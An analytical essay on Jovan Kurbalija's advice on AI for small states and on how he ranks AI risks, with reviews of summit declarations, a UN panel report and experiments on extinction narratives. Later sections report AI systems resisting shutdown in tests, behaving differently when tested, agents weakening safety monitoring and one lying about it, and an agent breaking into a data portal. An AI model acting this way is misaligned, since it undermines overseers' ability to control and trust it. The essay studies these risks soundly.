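In optimistic advice to small states, Kurbalija said that if he were prime minister of "Ruritania", he would invest in schools, local knowledge and open-source platforms, and would not worry about lacking a large language model. He suggests that countries that start late may even avoid wasting money on hardware. He supports this with an "AI Pareto paradox", in which 80% of investment goes into hardware and brings only marginal improvements. He took the 80% from the Pareto rule of thumb and gave no measurement of AI spending to support it.

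Better schools would help Ruritania whatever happens to AI. The advice on hardware works only while somebody else pays to train the models, since every open model Ruritania downloads began with an expensive training run in another country. Ruritania would also need enough computers and engineers to run the models.

Kurbalija's best example of how AI could help small states is a country with three diplomats in Geneva, apparently Djibouti, although the Kyoto captions print "Gibault". An AI system could read the transcripts of meetings they miss and alert them when a World Health Organization working group touches on their country's maritime security. Teleanu added that a foreign ministry could train a system on its own policy papers and use it to draft a first position, which diplomats would then have to rework.

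By the same argument, Kurbalija wants communities to record their own traditions on family, happiness and knowledge, so that European philosophy alone does not shape AI's answers. When a young Brazilian in Kyoto asked whether anyone was using AI to preserve the knowledge of small communities, Kurbalija said this was possible and desirable but that no such initiative existed. He was wrong, because Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had already built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings the community contributed.

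The shortage of text is a serious obstacle for small languages. Chatham House cites a study in which the training data for at least 15 languages was totally deficient, and warns that AI tools may produce gibberish that resembles the language. A local model trained only on such a language would have the same problem, so communities will often need to start from a large multilingual model. Recording oral knowledge is also risky, because AI companies can collect whatever a community publishes online. Te Hiku Media restricts the use of its data for this reason. Diplo publishes its material freely, although Kurbalija said in Kyoto that he was nervous about contributing it to OpenAI or Google.

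### Diplo's meeting reports

Diplo's conference reports are the best test of these ideas because anyone can read them. Its system turns a recording into a transcript, and AI then summarises the session, lists each speaker's arguments and draws a knowledge graph. At Kyoto, Kurbalija expected a finished report within about half an hour. Diplo had trained the system on years of reports its staff had written by hand. It had also processed speeches from the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and the results showed, for instance, that Bangladesh and Slovakia held similar views on climate change and digital commerce.

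Users can also question a chatbot that answers from the transcripts. Kurbalija insists that every answer name its sources and link to the passage and speaker. He said in 2024 that the big companies could do this too if they wanted. The rule is a good one, and readers need it because Diplo itself has made errors.

The transcript of Kurbalija's January 2026 forecast gives the name of Anthropic's model Claude as "Cloudy" and his fear of what was presumably "knowledge serfdom" as "knowledge seldom". It also attributes some of the moderator's words to him. The automatic summary attributes Kurbalija's complaint about students who let AI write their essays to the moderator, and repeats a figure of 4.6 billion for Nvidia's market value, which was in the trillions. Diplo's newsletter, Digital Watch's *Looking ahead* (2026), then advised readers to make sure they could switch between "OpenAI, Cloudy,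 or DeepSeek".

Readers can easily correct "Cloudy", but attributing a statement to the wrong person is more serious, especially in diplomacy. Digital Watch's automatic report on the Kyoto session credits Teleanu with a criticism of opaque AI systems that the official captions attribute to Kurbalija. If the speakers had been two delegations, a small mission relying on the report might have told its capital that the wrong country had made the criticism. Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of these reports. A careful diplomat would use them to find the right part of a meeting and then check the recording.

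Diplo teaches the same caution in its AI Apprenticeship, where participants learn about AI by building a chatbot or a simple agent. The first version takes five minutes, but Kurbalija says a good one needs at least two months. Participants discuss whether the answers make sense, whom they might offend and which biases are illegal or harmful. Kurbalija modelled the course on Swiss apprenticeships, in which apprentices usually spend years with an employer. He reports that forty people took the course in late 2024. Diplo has published little about how they later used what they learned.

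### The January 2026 forecasts, eleven months later

In the webinar where he forecast little progress on governance, Kurbalija also named three technological developments to watch in 2026: AI as a commodity, bottom-up AI and open source. The first has held up well for AI of any given ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

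Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also improved. In early December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among them on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. But the most capable models are not yet interchangeable. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude passed 85%.

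Kurbalija was also willing to bet that small models would run on mobile phones in 2026, which was safe because some phones already ran them. The strongest open models are far too large for that. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each, dozens of times what a phone has. A three-person mission may therefore lack the hardware to run a model even when it is open.

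Kurbalija was wrong to claim that large language models had stopped improving substantively. He said they had reached a plateau because of their conceptual and mathematical limits, and that more Nvidia processors would not produce better answers. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best model had scored about 5% in July 2025. Mathematics is easier to check than diplomacy, and models that improve at it may not write better diplomatic cables, but Kurbalija's claim was about the models in general.

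He also underestimated agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He expected some good applications but no critical development, because organisations take a long time to change. That may be true of many foreign ministries, but software companies moved much faster. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. By mid-October OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and one of its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Kurbalija had grounds for a better forecast, since he warned in the same hour that the connections people use to build agents were possible "backdoors" for attackers.

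Kurbalija predicted many small bursts in the stock market but no crash, because the AI bubble was "too big to burst". AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, and a month later it was still about an eighth below its October record. The PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter in two months. That was more than a small burst for owners of chip shares, but far less than the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost nearly four-fifths of its value. His forecast has held so far, though he never said how large a small burst could be.

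His reasoning was weaker than his forecast. Governments may rescue an industry that is too big to fail, but usually only after prices have collapsed. He also tied the bubble to the supposed plateau in the models, but share prices fell in a year when the models improved greatly. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political limits on data centres. Varoufakis dealt with this better in February, when he said both that AI was a bubble waiting to burst and that it would prove the naysayers wrong.

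### If the strongest models stay closed

Much of a small ministry's work does not need the best model. A local system can search an archive, summarise a meeting or draft a routine note while keeping confidential papers inside the building. Kurbalija's advice has become more practical for such tasks since January, because open models have improved and the same performance costs less.

But some work is competitive. A ministry that defends its network needs tools that can find a security hole before an attacker does, and a delegation may face negotiators whose AI reads drafts more closely than its own. A model that is good enough for filing may be too weak for these tasks. The leading companies also hold stronger models than the ones they sell, and Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the companies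 did so, Ruritania could not buy access at any price, and neither local systems nor interoperable standards would help.

Like Kurbalija, Brookings' *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* describes small local models as feasible and inexpensive, but it treats them as a complement to large ones. A ministry could keep its archive and annotations on its own machines and rent a stronger model for non-confidential work. Using the strongest models on confidential material would require terms that small states can rarely obtain alone, so they would have to negotiate together.

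## Does extinction risk get too much attention?

Kurbalija's worry that a few companies will hold the world's knowledge also affects how he ranks the dangers of AI. In November 2023, a week after the first international summit on AI safety, he argued that public debate concentrated too much on human extinction and too little on closer problems. Kurbalija, in *How can we deal with AI risks?*, sorts the risks into three types:

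- Short-term risks are "known knowns", such as job losses, mass-produced fake text and video, misuse of data and new cybersecurity threats. Existing law can often deal with them, he says, though governments need to make a more concerted effort.
- Mid-term risks are "known unknowns", which people can see coming without knowing how bad they will be. His example is a handful of companies that control AI knowledge and so gain power over business, private life and politics. He thought this could happen within five to ten years, and suggested competition, data protection and intellectual property law as remedies.
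- Long-term risks are "unknown unknowns", in which AI turns from servant into master and may threaten human survival.

He calls the long-term group "scary sci-fi stuff" but does not dismiss it, and he proposes two tools from climate policy to address it. One is scenario building, which means working out several possible futures and preparing for each. The other is the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious danger before the science is certain. He objects that extinction gets the most attention because it is the most dramatic risk, when governments should address all three groups.

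The scheme mixes up how soon a danger might arrive with how well people understand it. An unknown unknown is something nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have described for decades how people might lose control of AI, but they disagree about how likely that is. By Kurbalija's own definitions, loss of control is therefore a known unknown, like monopoly. His remedy also relies on scenarios, which nobody can write for a danger they have not imagined.

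In a January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija's main fear was still the concentration of knowledge, which he now called "techno-slavery". In Digital Watch's transcript, he also describes the discussion of AI bias and ethics as "probably inflated" and says that human rights experts neglect knowledge, education and dignity. He thinks that critics who focus on bias and those who focus on extinction both overlook the concentration of knowledge, a danger he places between the two.

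### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Kurbalija had good reason to say in 2023 that extinction dominated the debate. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the autumn, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. *Nature*'s editors had already asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

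Kurbalija's own example was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at the summit in England. He wrote that it focused heavily on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones only in passing and left out mid-term ones. He is right that it does not address monopolies, but he is less fair about the short-term risks. It has a paragraph on fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, and calls these issues "critically important", although its plan of work covers only risks from the most capable models.

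The Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "extinction". The Atlantic Council quotes its best-known phrase, a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration expresses special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, two of which Kurbalija lists as short-term risks. Still, Kurbalija's description of Bletchley as futuristic has some basis. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Bletchley was unusual in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of mental work.

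Later summits moved away from this. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to define how much risk they would tolerate and to test their models against those limits. The Paris summit in February 2025 was supposed to build on these promises, but according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", and the summit left an international scientific report on AI safety to a side event. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the extreme disappointment of civil society groups that had welcomed the British summit. A year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), an automatic summary, Kurbalija had contrasted Britain's concern about extinction with France's interest in open-source AI.

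India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi an "impact" summit. The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN's scientific panel, defended it in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. He said more than 60% of the events dealt with safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, and that India had chosen not to lead with existential risk when AI could improve health care and schools. The figure combines three broad subjects, so it doesn't show how many events dealt with catastrophic risk.

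### The case for putting catastrophe first

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, argues that governments give too little attention to the risk of catastrophe. He co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science offers no guarantee that people with bad intentions won't use AI to cause a catastrophe, or that an AI system won't cause one by itself.

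The lack of a guarantee proves little by itself, because science can't give one for many other technologies either. The argument's main support is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which describes a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Companies are giving these systems more freedom to act, but developers have no reliable way to control highly autonomous ones. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

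Better testing may not close the gap. Leading models can increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them, so a good result is less reassuring than it looks. AI also writes a large share of the developers' new code (75%, by one estimate in the report). Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to solve the control problem.

The panel calls the policy problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they make costly decisions, but by the time it is clear they may have no good options left. A parliament can study the first deepfake cases and then amend the law, but it could not do the same after a permanent loss of control over AI. Even a modest probability of such an outcome can therefore justify early action. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. This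 argument is the best answer to Kurbalija because he ranks risks largely by when they might arrive, and a later danger may need earlier preparation if nobody can undo it.

The breadth of the panel gives its warning some weight. Its members include Americans, Chinese and Russians, and Ressa told a United Nations briefing that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because everyone had to agree on it. According to the report itself, however, no member need endorse every point. The report's executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction or give a probability.

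The same summary covers deepfakes, mental health and unequal access to AI. The report cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. It also describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot urged him to "come home". The panel therefore addresses catastrophic risks alongside present harms, which is close to what Kurbalija asked for in 2023. Bengio differs from him mainly on how urgent the catastrophic risks are.

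### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

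If news about extinction risk distracts people from present harms, its readers should worry less about those harms than the control group does. For each rating, the table shows the difference from the control group in the first experiment that measured it and in the largest experiment, which repeated the questions with 4,800 Americans.

| Rating after reading extinction headlines | First result | Repeat, June 2024 |
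|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the −0.42 result supports the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts people from immediate harms. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the repeat experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

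Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. A more serious limitation is that Kurbalija was complaining about governments and their declarations, while the experiments measured individual opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, saying that the study is evidence against distraction in people's minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but says that outsized attention to superintelligence undermines effective rules.

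Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest analysis of whether extinction talk distracts institutions, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the distraction argument into four claims: that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer attention to the future and leads politicians to legislate for future risks. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would harm work on present problems. They find little support for the claims. For instance, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in other industries have usually played down the risks of their products.

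Swoboda and colleagues' political examples are mixed evidence. Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which targeted catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models. These cases show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues do concede that talk of extinction can distract somewhat from present harms and that the two concerns sometimes compete.

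The later summits in Paris and New Delhi are a rough test of whether talk of extinction had been keeping jobs and monopolies off the agenda, because governments talked about it less there. In Paris, leaders preferred to talk about innovation and speeding up AI. The researcher Sangeeta Mahapatra writes in GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the New Delhi summit left potential job losses and rising electricity demand unaddressed. Job losses come first on Kurbalija's list of short-term risks. The wish to attract AI investment seems to draw attention away from such risks at least as much as the fear of extinction does.

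Kurbalija has a better argument about small countries. According to the automatic summary of his January 2024 forecasts, he said that AI as a whole was using up the limited "bandwidth" of diplomats and academics, while developing countries still needed to work on infrastructure, data protection and e-commerce. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention is not always zero-sum. That may be true of the United States government, which can staff several offices, but a mission with three diplomats has less time for talks on e-commerce if one of them spends an afternoon at a meeting about superintelligence.

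### Is loss of control still an "unknown unknown"?

When Kurbalija wrote his essay, the argument that people could lose control of AI rested mostly on theory. In theory, an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. AI systems have since acted to avoid being switched off in laboratory tests. Sceptics object that the experimenters build artificial situations to provoke this behaviour, which is a fair reason not to read too much into any one test.

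The cases from ordinary use are harder to dismiss. In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent with their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Both cases show, on a small scale, the failure that the theory predicted, though neither came close to a permanent loss of control. They happened three years after Kurbalija described that failure as a concern for the distant future.

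The same month, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

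Both sides can use this review. Kurbalija could say that an outside evaluator found the danger low in 2026, so governments may reasonably spend more time on harms that are already occurring. But a danger that is low because the models are limited will grow as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. In January 2026, Kurbalija mistakenly believed that language models had reached a plateau. If they had, the risk would have stayed low, and he could have left the subject for later.

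The "long-term" label is also out of date. According to the panel's report, the risk of losing control of agents grows significantly as they get more freedom to act. Companies are already giving them that freedom, and nobody knows how bad the result could be. This fits Kurbalija's definition of a mid-term risk, and he wanted governments to start addressing such risks at once.

### Did doomsday talk sour Americans on AI?

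Kurbalija has also suggested that talk of extinction affects public opinion. In the January 2026 webinar he said that Americans' low enthusiasm for AI had several causes, "including the doomsday scenarios the last two or three years". Later polls are consistent with this. In a Quinnipiac survey in September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

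These figures do not show where the fear came from. Someone who dislikes AI because of jobs or data centres may well say yes when a pollster asks about human survival. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The extinction statement and mass use of ChatGPT both came in those months, so the timing doesn't identify the cause. In the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so such news probably has some effect.

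Attention to extinction risk is unlikely to be the main reason attitudes to AI differ between countries. The 2023 statement received news coverage worldwide, yet in a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Local experience of jobs, growth and government probably explains more of that gap.

The remark also fits badly with the distraction argument, because if doomsday scenarios turned Americans against AI as a whole, they probably increased support for regulating present harms too. The word "doomsday" implies that the fear is mistaken, but given the panel's report, a person who is somewhat concerned about human survival is not obviously misinformed.

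### Can the same rules serve both concerns?

To a large extent, the same regulatory tools can address both present harms and extinction risk. Kurbalija argued that governments should use the full range of existing tools, and the United Nations panel agrees that most of the instruments needed already exist. One is incident reporting, since a regulator could require a company to report both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that disables its monitor. Another is independent testing. Companies now largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. Inspectors with better access could look for both kinds of fault.

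In January 2024 Kurbalija praised the EU's AI Act for covering both immediate and extinction risks, and he was right. The Act bans some present abuses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them.

However, law cannot supply a missing technical method. A regulator can order a developer to keep an agent under control, but neither knows how to verify that the developer has succeeded. Applied strictly, the precautionary principle, one of Kurbalija's own tools, would stop a company from releasing a highly autonomous system until it could prove the system controllable, which no company can do today. He has not said whether he would accept such a halt. Scenario building, another of his tools, is easier to agree on. Kawamori's *Global push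 for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* quotes Bengio as wanting more governments to understand the scenarios for AI's future development.

The concerns do conflict over open models. Kurbalija's answer to monopoly is running one's own AI, which usually means downloading a model that someone else has published. The panel accepts that this protects sensitive data and independence, but warns that anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards without the producer being able to see or stop it. According to the automatic summary of his January 2024 talk, Kurbalija acknowledged that people can misuse open models, while closed ones are not transparent. In his 2023 essay, he also expects "complex and delicate trade-offs" but does not name any.

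The benefits of openness clearly outweigh the danger for a model that drafts diplomatic notes, but not for one that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Governments could test models for danger, allow open release up to a set level, and require supervised access above it. That would leave the strongest systems with the few companies whose power Kurbalija fears, so small states would need a say in who gets access and on what terms.
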